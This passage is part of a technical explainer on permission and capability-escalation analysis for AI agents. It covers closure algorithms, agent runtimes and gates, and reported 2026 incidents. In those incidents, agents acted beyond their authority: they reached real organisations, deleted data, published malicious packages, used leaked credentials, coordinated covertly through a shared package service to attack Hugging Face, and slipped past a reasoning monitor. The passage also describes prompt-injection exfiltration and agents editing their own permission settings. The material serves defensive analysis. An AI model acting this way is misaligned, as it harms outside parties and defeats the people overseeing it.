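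The tool rejects any new value for five of the six settings because it cannot always determine whether the value is narrower or wider. It does so even when the owner requests the change in conversation, because it cannot distinguish the owner's messages from a stranger's. The owner has to edit the file directly.

An agent with a shell can also edit the file directly, and an agent is allowed to turn on the shell. If the analyst enters both actions as commands, a search will find that the agent can use them to change every protected setting. Hossain and Mahmud warn that operators who rely on the check must not give the agent a shell, so the operator would also have to protect the setting that turns it on.

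Claude Code's sandbox can block this route. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands cannot write to the settings files that Claude Code loads, and no allow rule can override this protection. But the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's file-editing tools follow the permission rules instead. Anthropic notes that in the mode that turns off permission prompts, these tools can write to the settings folder without approval. An administrator can disable that mode.

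An organisation can also put its rules in a level that only administrators control. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that user and project settings cannot override this level, although for some settings a stricter value set at a lower level still applies. An administrator can make Claude Code ignore permission rules from every lower level. Edits to those rules then have no effect, so the analyst can leave them out. However, anyone with administrator rights on the machine can edit the managed file itself. If an agent can run unsandboxed commands with those rights, the analyst should treat it as able to edit the whole policy.

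## Harmless permissions that become dangerous in combination

Protecting the settings keeps the operator's rules in force, but those rules may still let an agent combine harmless rights into a dangerous capability. In the two-agent company, both delegation chains obey attenuation, yet a worker that receives write access from one and the deploy key from the other can run its own code on the production server. The attenuation theorem limits each chain to its own root grant and does not cover an agent that combines rights from several chains.

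### Closure

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models such dangers with rules that can have several preconditions. Under each rule, whoever has every capability in a set S gains everything in a set T. Such rules form a directed hypergraph, in which an arrow can start from several points instead of just one, as in an ordinary graph. The model is monotone, meaning that nobody ever loses a capability.

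The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is the smallest set that contains A and to which no rule can add anything. A program can compute it in rounds:

C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ plus the results of every rule whose preconditions all lie in Cᵢ

The computation of cl(A) stops when a round adds nothing to the set, as in the fixed-point analysis of monotone systems with a fixed set of agents. If F is the set of dangerous capabilities, A is safe when cl(A) contains no member of F.

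The company needs three capabilities and one rule, {write, key} → run, where `run` is the only member of F:

| Worker starts with | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| write | write | yes |
| key | key | yes |
| write, key | write, key, run | no |

These sets do not record which agent holds what. Spera tests a group of agents by pooling everything they hold, which is right for agents that can pass anything to one another. Under the stricter rules, agents may pass rights only to their own workers, and the company is safe. The pooled test still finds a danger, because Lead and Ops together hold write access and the key.

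The operator can avoid this false alarm by recording who holds each capability, so that "Lead's worker has write" and "Ops's worker has write" are separate items. The closure then gives the same result as Sandhu's unfolding, with both workers reaching `run` under the original rules and neither reaching it under the stricter ones.

### Why two safe sets can have an unsafe union

Spera's main theorem is that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe, and the table contains the proof. Let A = {write} and B = {key}. The only rule requires both capabilities, so cl(A) = A and cl(B) = B, and neither contains `run`. The union A ∪ B meets both preconditions, so its closure contains `run`.

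This cannot happen if every rule has a single precondition. In that case, one can trace each capability in cl(A ∪ B) back through a chain of rules to one starting capability, which lies in A or in B. Therefore

cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B)

and if neither closure contains a dangerous capability, their union doesn't either.

Spera acknowledges that researchers in logic and security have known about this effect for decades, and offers the theorem as a precise statement of it for AI agents. The theorem implies that a vendor who certifies agents one at a time has not certified any system that combines them. The operator can easily check such a system by computing the closure of the combined set. Adding an agent requires a new check, but removing one does not, because a smaller starting set has a smaller closure.

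### A fast algorithm and its equivalent in Datalog

Computing the closure in rounds wastes time by rechecking every rule in every round. Spera's algorithm keeps a counter for each rule instead:

1. Set each rule's counter to its number of preconditions, and put the starting capabilities on a to-do list.
2. Take a capability off the list and subtract one from the counter of every rule that requires it.
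3. If a counter reaches zero, add that rule's results to the list, except those that have been on it before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

In the company example, the rule's counter starts at two. Processing `write` lowers it to one, and processing `key` lowers it to zero, which adds `run` to the list. With n capabilities and m rules of at most k preconditions each, the running time is O(n + mk), because each capability joins the list at most once and each counter falls at most k times. For 10,000 capabilities and 50,000 rules with three preconditions each, the algorithm does at most 150,000 subtractions.

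Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, proves that this analysis is equivalent to running a program in propositional Datalog. Datalog is a database language whose programs derive new facts from stored ones by if-then rules, and its propositional form has no variables. The company's program has two rules:

```
has(write) and has(key)  =>  has(run)
has(run)                 =>  forbidden
```

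A starting set is unsafe exactly when the program derives `forbidden` from it. The proof is that the capability computation and the Datalog program start with the same items and add the results of the same rules in each round, so they stop at the same set. Any propositional Datalog program can also be translated into capability rules by treating each fact as a capability.

The equivalence lets operators use existing database methods. One, provenance, finds the smallest sets of starting facts behind each derived fact, so it can show that `run` came from `write` and `key` together. Another updates the result after a change without recomputing it from scratch. If the operator withdraws a rule, this method removes every fact that depended on it, then restores those that other rules still support.

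Closure analysis cannot express a condition such as "lacks `author`" from the company's role policy, because adding facts to a Datalog program of this kind never removes a conclusion. The operator has to leave such conditions out of the capability rules and accept the false alarms.

Rules with many parameters also remain slow to analyze. Without variables, PASS_KEY needs a separate rule for every choice of giver and receiver, or 1,600 rules for forty agents, and the algorithm's running time grows linearly with the length of this expanded list.

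### How common joint dependencies are

Spera examined 900 records of multi-step tool use from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench. In 42.6% of the records (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench), at least one step needed two or more earlier capabilities together.

The figure depends on an automatic labelling rule. Two people also labelled a tenth of the records by hand, and for ToolBench they agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that people can recognise joint dependencies consistently, but does not measure how often the automatic rule is right. Spera, who had not yet run the planned tests on two further collections, concedes that the rule may overcount or undercount these dependencies.

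Most of these dependencies are harmless. In Spera's travel agent example, issuing an itinerary requires both a flight booking and a hotel booking. The result therefore does not show how often agents hold dangerous combinations, but it does suggest that a model in which every capability has a single precondition would misrepresent a large share of ordinary agent work.

### A hardness claim that fails

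Some of Spera's other results do not follow from the definitions. One concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe sets that become safe if any single capability is removed. In the company, {write, key} is one. Spera states that deciding whether a given set B is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, but the definition gives a fast test:

1. Compute cl(B) and check that it contains a dangerous capability.
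2. For each capability b in B, compute the closure of B without b and check that it contains none.

The test takes |B| + 1 closure computations, or eleven for a set of ten capabilities. Smaller subsets don't need to be checked, because each is contained in one of the sets from step 2. The test runs in polynomial time, so the problem can be coNP-complete only if P equals NP.

The error is in the problem the proof starts from, which is deciding whether a set is a minimal transversal of several groups. A transversal has at least one member from each group, and it is minimal if removing any member leaves some group without one. Spera correctly translates this problem into one about minimal unsafe sets, but wrongly treats it as coNP-complete. It is easy too, because both conditions can be checked directly. Spera's Datalog paper repeats the coNP-completeness claim.

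There may still be too many minimal unsafe sets to find them all. Suppose deployment requires twenty checks, and an agent can pass each one with either of two capabilities. Forty-one rules describe this system, but it has 2^20, or about a million, minimal unsafe sets of starting capabilities. Spera proposes computing the full list once and comparing each new group of agents with it. A single closure computation can also determine whether a group is unsafe, and it needs only the forty-one rules.

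Deciding whether a proposed list of minimal dangerous combinations is complete is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a combination missing from the list is easy to verify. The hardness proof encodes a 3-SAT formula as in the trust-management proof, with a "true" and a "false" capability for each variable. The rules make it dangerous to hold both capabilities for the same variable, or to hold any set that makes every clause true. If the proposed list contains only the contradictory pairs, a missing combination would have at most one value for each variable and satisfy every clause. The list is therefore complete exactly when the formula has no solution. Operators who write such lists by hand face this problem when they check for omissions.

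### A claim of diminishing returns

Spera also states that the number of capabilities an agent gains is submodular, which means that a new capability never adds more when the agent already has more. The company's three capabilities are a counterexample. Adding `key` gives one capability to an agent that starts with nothing, but two to an agent that already has `write`, because having both gives it the third.

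The proof relies on a general theorem that is false as Spera states it. The theorem is supposed to show that the size of the closure has diminishing returns in every system of this kind, but the company is a counterexample. It does hold if every rule has a single precondition, because each starting capability then contributes a fixed set of results, and combining capabilities can produce overlap but no new results.

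A guarantee for greedy selection also fails. An operator might estimate how much an agent could gain from two extra permissions by adding the most valuable permission first and then the next. According to Spera's corollary, this estimate is at least 63% of the true maximum. But suppose two permissions each unlock one further capability, while `write` and `key` unlock nothing separately and a hundred capabilities together. The greedy method picks the first two permissions and finds a gain of four, counting the permissions themselves, while the true maximum is 102.

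A third problem is in the proof that Spera's "safe audit surface", a map of what an agent could safely acquire next, is complete. The proof assumes that every safe first step supplies the last missing precondition of some rule. But an agent with neither `write` nor `key` can safely acquire `write` first, and it would still need `key` to complete the company's only rule. An operator therefore cannot treat the map as a full list of an agent's routes.

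These errors don't affect the closure algorithm, the theorem about unsafe unions or the translation into Datalog, because the proofs of those results don't use the faulty claims.

### Checking capabilities in pairs

A simpler approach is to list the pairs of capabilities that an agent must not hold together. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a runtime that issues a short-lived capability token for each approved tool call and refuses any token that would complete a forbidden pair. Before deployment, an analyser classifies every pair as permitted or prohibited. It also looks for permitted pairs that would let an agent access sensitive data and send it out, and checks whether the policy lets each declared workflow obtain the tokens it needs.

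| Policy | Capabilities | Pairs | Prohibited pairs | Routes for leaking data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 8 | 28 | 6 | none |
| Banking | 11 | 55 | 9 | none |

The analyser also found that no agent could ever use `delete_customer` in the customer-service policy, because one rule required another capability first and a second rule prohibited holding both. The researchers corrected a similar mistake in the banking policy, after which all six of its workflows were possible.

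This analysis can miss a danger that needs three capabilities. Suppose the company adds a review step, so that running code on the server requires write access, the power to approve changes and the deploy key. Any two of these are harmless together, so an operator has no reason to prohibit any pair. The analyser would report all three pairs as permitted, and the runtime would then issue all three tokens.

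An operator who knows about the danger can name all three capabilities in one rule, but AGENTCAP turns such a rule into a ban on each pair. This prevents the danger, but it also stops an agent that writes code and reads the key without being able to approve anything. The policy language cannot allow any two of the capabilities while forbidding all three together.

Closure analysis could fill the gap. The operator would list the maximal sets of capabilities that the pair rules allow together and compute the closure of each. Their subsets need no separate check, since a subset's closure contains nothing that the larger set's closure lacks. This is trivial for the banking policy, whose eleven capabilities have only 2,048 subsets, but the number of maximal sets can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities.

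AGENTCAP's rule concerns tokens that an agent already holds in the session, but tokens can expire quickly. In the paper's example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds. If expired tokens no longer count as held, an agent could read customer data, wait for the read token to expire, and then obtain a token for sending email while the data is still in its context. The role policy that let an author resign and become a releaser had the same loophole, so the operator should check how the runtime handles expiry.

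### Checking each request against the session

*Bounded Agents* closes that loophole by recording the types of action taken in each session. Its runtime sorts tool calls into types, such as reading a document or sending an external message, and blocks any call that would complete a prohibited pair of types.

The paper proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a prohibited outcome if, for every such outcome, the list includes at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. A sequence that produced one would have to include both actions of a listed pair, but the runtime would refuse the second because the first would already be in the history. The proof depends on the runtime handling requests one at a time. Otherwise, two subagents could each pass the check before either action entered the history.

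When a danger takes three steps, the operator can list the ordered sequences to prohibit. For example, the runtime can stop an agent from reading a confidential document, copying it to a shared file and then sending that file internally, while still allowing any two of those steps together. Each rule covers only one order, so if the company's agents could write, approve and read the key in any order, the operator would need to list all six.

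The guarantee depends heavily on how complete the list is. In a test on 544 data-stealing cases from the benchmark InjecAgent, the complete list blocked every attack. When the researcher removed a single pair, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. The runtime also lifts the ban on a pair, though not on longer sequences, if the user's stated task explicitly calls for both actions. A user who asks the agent to summarise confidential documents and email them to a client may remove the ban that would have stopped a planted instruction from emailing them elsewhere.

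The checks also block legitimate work. The paper tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 AgentDojo cases, each combining a user's task with a planted instruction. The share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the runtime refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. These figures cover all the runtime's checks, including limits based on the user's stated task, so they do not isolate the effect of the pair rules.

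In a separate test, the researcher inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, to simulate a model that the attacker fully controls. Without protection, 75% to 100% of the attempts to send data out succeeded, depending on the domain, while none succeeded with it.

The history covers only one session, so an agent can read a document in one session and send it in another. If the company's two agents share a session, a ban on combining code changes with reading the key would block ordinary releases, in which the lead agent changes the code and the operations agent reads the key. If each agent has its own session, the ban would no longer block these releases, but the runtime would not connect actions that one agent takes on behalf of the other.

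### Tracking where information goes

SEAgent, the runtime that Ji and colleagues built, distinguishes related actions from unrelated ones by recording how information moves in a graph. The graph contains users, agents, tools and databases, with an arrow for each request, message or result that passes between them. A policy describes a forbidden path in this graph. Under one policy, for example, SEAgent blocks a call if information from an unverified outside source could have reached a tool that changes something important.

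If one agent reads a confidential file while another sends a public newsletter, and no information passes between them, SEAgent finds no path from the file to the newsletter. A rule based only on the session's history would block the newsletter. However, SEAgent cannot detect which information a model uses, so once an agent has read the file, every later call by that agent lies on a path from the file, even if the call contains nothing confidential.

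SEAgent resets the graph after each round of conversation because old arrows would cause false alarms. A language model then selects entries from a stored record to carry into the next round, and SEAgent restores their arrows. A planted instruction that takes effect only at the user's next request therefore stays linked to the outside source it came from.

Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded in their tests with four kinds of protective policy. But SEAgent allows any call that no policy matches, so its operator also needs a complete list of dangers. The policies also depend on labels, such as whether a source is trustworthy and how sensitive a tool is, and a wrong label can allow calls that the operator meant to block.

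### Which policies a gate can enforce

All three runtimes contain a gate, which is software that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect. *What Can Be Enforced?* determines which policies a gate can enforce without interfering with agents that comply. Every violation of such a policy must become certain at a particular action, and the gate must be able to recognise that action from its memory of what has happened.

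"Send nothing after the user revokes access" meets both conditions, because the first message after revocation is a violation and the gate only has to store whether access has been revoked. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" fails the first condition. The gate has to allow a requested payment because a confirmation may follow, and it cannot take the payment back if the confirmation never comes. A deadline makes the policy enforceable. If the confirmation must come within ten actions and the first nine pass without it, the gate can refuse any tenth action except the confirmation.

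A ban on escalation is enforceable in this sense because every escalation reaches the dangerous capability at a definite step. A gate can block that step even in a system whose safety is undecidable. In the encoding of a Turing machine, for instance, it could block any command that enters `final`, without having to determine whether the machine would ever get that far.

This works only if the runtime controls the last step. If the company's server accepts code from anyone who presents the key, deployment happens outside the runtime. The gate must then stop an agent that has one of the two rights from getting the other, which is possible only if the operator has already identified the combination as dangerous.

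Analysing a gate's policy in advance can be much harder than enforcing it. Whether a policy ever forbids anything is undecidable with two counters that go up and down, but in PSPACE for the paper's class of policies whose counters only go up. The PSPACE proof simplifies the policy in three ways:

- If the policy compares a counter only with a limit of 1,000, all values above 1,000 have the same effect. The analysis needs to distinguish only 1,002 values, from 0 to 1,000 and "more".
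- If the policy keeps a separate total for each supplier, and these totals never affect one another, any violation already occurs with a single supplier. The analysis can track one supplier, however many the company has.
- The number of remaining states is finite but may be exponential. A search that guesses each next action needs to remember only the current state and a step count, so it uses a polynomial amount of memory.

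For the question to stay decidable, the policy must not compare one counter with another. Suppose one counter records approvals requested and another records approvals answered. Both only go up, but their difference, the number of approvals outstanding, can go up and down, and comparing the counters shows when it is zero. Two such pairs can therefore simulate the two counters that make the question undecidable.

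### What a gate cannot tell a designer in advance

*What Can Be Enforced?* proves that a designer cannot determine how well a gate will work from logs recorded before it was switched on, because blocking an action can change what the agent does next. Replaying the logs shows only how many of the recorded actions the gate would have blocked.

The proof compares two agents that each make two requests. Half of their first requests are violations, and the gate cannot distinguish these from the harmless ones. If the first request goes through, the second is always harmless, so without a gate the two agents produce identical logs. A gate that must prevent every violation has to block both agents' first requests. The first agent then makes a harmless request, which the gate can allow. The second agent tries again, and half of its new requests are violations, so the gate must block all of these too.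 On average, the gate blocks half a harmless request per run for the first agent and one for the second.

The paper also tested this effect with gates that use a language model to judge each call. A gate with a small judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A separate comparison covered 389 cases from three of AgentDojo's four task groups, each run with and without this gate. In that comparison, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With a larger judge that blocked less, 29 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it. A designer who counted only blocked attacks would have missed those that appeared after the gate intervened.

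Permission analysis avoids part of this problem because it assumes that agents may try every permitted sequence of actions, including after a refusal. But a gate that prohibits pairs of actions also makes some tasks impossible, which the analysis has to check for separately. A worker that reads the key early in a session can no longer write code, and it may discover this only halfway through a task that needs both.

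If a task needs a fixed list of capabilities, the designer can check the list for prohibited pairs, as AGENTCAP's analyser does for workflows. If there are several ways to do each part of the task, the designer must choose one for each part so that the combination contains no prohibited pair. Because a session's history only grows, this is the same problem as reaching a role under mutual exclusion without revocation, which Jha and colleagues proved NP-complete. If a policy makes a task impossible, the operator sees only a series of refusals at run time. The operator of the customer-service agents would have seen every request for `delete_customer` fail, with no sign that two of the policy's rules contradicted each other.

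## What the analysis assumes about the running system

A proof of safety is about a matrix and a list of commands that an analyst wrote down. The agents act in running software, which may allow more. For monotone systems, one can state exactly when the proof carries over. Let m(x) be the matrix of all the rights that agents can really use when the running system is in state x, and let M₀ be the analyst's starting matrix. Two conditions are enough:

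1. m(x₀) ⊆ M₀, where x₀ is the real starting state.
2. Whenever the running system can move from a state x to a state y, the analyst's commands can turn any matrix that contains m(x) into one that contains m(y).

By induction, for every state the system reaches, the commands can reach a matrix that contains all of that state's rights. If no reachable matrix contains the dangerous capability, no real state does either. The analyst's description must not leave anything out, but it may include too much, which at worst causes false alarms.

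For an operator, this comes down to five assumptions:

- Every action passes a check that decides correctly, and no agent can avoid or alter the check.
- The list of commands is complete.
- Each tool does only what its entry in the matrix says.
- No credential lies outside the matrix. A key works for whoever presents it, so a key that an agent can find on a web page is a right that the agent can get.
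- The starting matrix matches the settings actually in force.

The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the standard term "trusted computing base" for the parts of the system that must work correctly. These include the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the software that allows or refuses each action, but not the model. Because an agent can send requests to these parts, the paper also treats the model as a possible attacker. The parts must withstand any request, just as an operating system must withstand calls from a hostile program.

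*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a security assessment holds only for one set of components, so a change to the trusted parts or to what a request can do requires a new assessment. An update to a single tool can invalidate a proof that an agent's permissions cannot escalate, even if the permissions stay the same.

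They also doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on a check that is itself a language model. If such a check wrongly allows 1% of forbidden actions and its errors are independent, an agent that attempts 300 forbidden actions has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

### How one general tool empties the matrix

Suppose the two-agent company removes PASS_KEY, and the analysis finds the system safe. Both agents also have a shell, which runs any command on their machine, and both use the same account. The deploy key is a file that this account can read. Lead has no right to the key in the matrix, but it can open the file from its shell. If the shell has network access, Lead can then present the key to the production server.

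To correct the matrix, the analyst has to replace the entry for the shell with every file the account can open, every program it can start and every server it can reach. Agents that share an account and each have a shell then have identical rows. For forty such agents and sixty objects, the matrix has 2,400 cells but only one distinct row of sixty. Network access makes this worse, because any two agents that can post to the same website can also pass credentials to each other.

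Tools that look much narrower can have the same problem. Claude Code used to run a network-testing command without asking for approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attacker could plant an instruction that made the agent use this command to send secrets from a developer's machine. The approval check worked as designed, but the command could do more than test a connection. In all eleven attacks on agent products that the paper reviews, information flowed where it should not have, but only three involved a failure to check every request. These cases were chosen as examples, so the counts don't show how common each failure is.

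Operators often cannot tell what a tool's entry should contain. Surapani and colleagues cite one study that counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and another that found the servers providing such tools often run with broad access to the host machine. Agents that work through a web browser are also difficult to analyze because their tools are clicks and keystrokes, and permission to click covers both reading a comment and deleting a project. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where these two actions look different.

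The operator can set limits underneath a shell, such as a separate account for each agent and a short list of servers it may contact. The shell's entry in the matrix then contains only what those limits allow, so the matrix is informative again. But the proof now depends on the software that enforces the limits. OpenAI used this arrangement in its research environment. According to OpenAI, agents there could have a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer, while separate controls governed their network access.

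### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The agents reached real people and a public software project, whose maintainer refused their malicious code. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

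AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. The agents therefore had excess authority, and none broke out of the sandbox. It was wrong to assume that the tool would do only what its entry listed, because a connection that can download tools can also reach people. If AISI had declared contact with outsiders a dangerous capability, an analyst would have found it in a correct starting matrix without searching. Analyzing each run separately would still have missed that agents in later runs used instructions and accounts that one agent had left on a public site.

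The incidents that Anthropic assessed in September began with a misconfiguration that left internet access open during hacking exercises, although every prompt said there was none. In seven runs, four of Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of real organisations. One model downloaded a company's user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and it reached a security vendor's database.

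The open connection was excess authority that the operator didn't know about, rather than an enforcement failure. Anthropic wanted the internet blocked, but the test environment followed its settings, which allowed the connection, and an analysis of those settings would have found it. The failed assumption was that the starting matrix matched the settings. The mistake also affected the agents' reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the model could reach it.

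Mythos 5 entered the vendor's database with a credential that had leaked from one of the 15 systems. This step was escalation because the model did not start with the right to access the database, and the database accepted the credential as valid. The assumption that the matrix covered every credential was false.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Its new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught such behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. This is an example of the weakness Christodorescu and colleagues see in using a model as a check.

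In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR did not examine how far the attack got. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. The agents later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

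This incident combined all three kinds of failure. The agents first communicated in May, through the internal service that supplied their software packages. They didn't need to exploit a flaw, because they had excess authority: the credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them leave notes for one another. An analyst who modeled the service as read-only would have concluded that the agents were isolated. The analysis would have shown that they could pool whatever they found, including credentials, if it had treated the service as a shared object they could also write to.

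The agents exploited unknown software flaws to reach the internet from there and later to take over servers, which is enforcement failure. In between, they used Hugging Face credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet. This was escalation, because the credentials were valid and gave the agents rights they had lacked.

| Incident | What agents reached | Failed assumption | Kind |
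|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | real people and a software project | the tool does only what its entry says | excess authority |
| Anthropic | the internet | the starting matrix matches the settings | excess authority |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | a vendor's database | no credential lies outside the matrix | escalation |
| OpenAI, messages | agents meant to be isolated | the tool does only what its entry says | excess authority |
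| OpenAI, exposed credentials | Hugging Face accounts | no credential lies outside the matrix | escalation |
| OpenAI, software flaws | the internet, then servers at both companies | every action passes a correct check | enforcement failure |

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, sorts these events into containment failures, in which agents defeat security controls, and authority failures, in which they misuse access they already have. An agent that finds a valid credential fits neither description well, because it defeats no control but gains a right it did not start with. Separating this case matters in practice because the owner can stop the server from accepting the credential by revoking it, but not by strengthening the sandbox around the server or narrowing the agent's starting permissions.

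### Software flaws as missing commands

For a permission analysis, a software flaw is a command that nobody wrote. Suppose the company's build server compiles the code in the repository and stores a copy of the deploy key. If a flaw gives anyone who can submit code access to that copy, the system has one more command:

```
command FLAW(agent)
  if   write in (agent, Repo)
  then enter read into (agent, Key)
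```

Lead can then reach `run` in two steps, FLAW and DEPLOY, even though the operator has removed PASS_KEY.

The flaw existed before anyone found it, so the proof never covered the running system. That gap did little harm while no agent could find the flaw, but a model that is better at finding flaws can use commands its predecessor could not. Fixing one flaw removes only one such command. After the first break-ins, OpenAI rebuilt the package service and blocked the known routes, but its agents regained internet access on July 8, the day after the tests resumed.

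Analysts can account for unknown flaws by assuming that a particular component has one. They give that component's rights to every agent that can send it data, then repeat the analysis. With 50 components, this takes 50 runs, and testing every pair takes another 1,225. The operator learns whether one or two flaws would be enough for an escalation.

Finding the smallest sufficient number of flaws is NP-hard. Suppose deployment requires one capability from each of several groups, and a flaw in a component supplies a capability in every group the component belongs to. The analyst then has to find the smallest set of components that covers all the groups, which is the set cover problem. Testing only pairs of flaws avoids this difficulty but may miss what capable agents can do, since OpenAI's agents combined several flaws.

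### Proving the enforcement code correct

Enforcement failures are not inevitable, because one can also prove things about the enforcement code. The proof that an operator would want for a permission check is that, for every policy R and every call q,

check(R, q) = allow ⇒ q ∉ M(R)

where M(R) is the set of calls that the policy denies. A second proof would have to show that the runtime never carries out a call unless the check has allowed it.

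Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source correctly.

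The proofs start from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that 239 such programs exit normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. No amount of testing could establish this, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs.

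These proofs rule out one important class of missing commands, since attackers often use memory errors to take control of a program. They do not show that a program makes the right decisions. A permission check that allowed every call would never crash, so it could pass such a proof. The proofs also cover only the listed entry points, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, so an operator still has to assume that the real machine behaves like the model.

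Even a perfect proof that the enforcement code is correct would not remove excess permissions. AISI's sandbox held, but agents used the internet access that AISI had given them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy matches what people intended.

### Removing false alarms

An analyst who worries about omitting commands will include some that might not work, so the analysis may report escalations that cannot occur. If most of its reports are false, the operator may stop reading them.

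Analysts can refine the model in a loop, known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. Analyse the cautious model. If it is safe, stop, because the running system is safe too under the five assumptions.
2. If the analysis finds an escalation, check each of its steps against the real rules, or replay it in a test copy of the system.
3. If every step works, the escalation is real, and the operator has to fix it.
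4. If a step cannot happen, add the reason to the model and return to step 1.

Suppose the company has given its two agents separate accounts, but the analyst begins by assuming that a shell gives access to everything on the machine. In the first escalation the analysis finds, Lead opens the key file. This fails in the test copy because the file belongs to the operations agent's account, so the analyst revises the analysis to treat the two accounts separately. In the next escalation, Lead changes a release script in the repository. The operations agent runs the script under its own account, and the script copies the key to a place where Lead can read it. This works in the test copy, so the second escalation is real. The operator could prevent it by keeping the script where Lead cannot change it.

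The reason added in step 4 must be something the system always enforces. A replay can fail because a server was down or because the AI model stopped. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most cases. Removing that step from the analysis after one refusal would have hidden a real danger.

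A good refinement also removes many false alarms at once. If the analyst excluded only the exact sequence that failed, the next run might find the same escalation with a different worker, and in a system with unlimited workers this could continue forever. Separating the two accounts removes every false escalation in which one agent's shell opens the other's private files. VAC, the tool for role policies, automates a short version of this process with its cautious and exact translations. Because safety is undecidable in general, no refinement method can settle every case.

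Changing the system can take less work than refining the model. If a reported escalation depends on a permission that no task needs, the operator can remove the permission without finding out whether the escalation was real.
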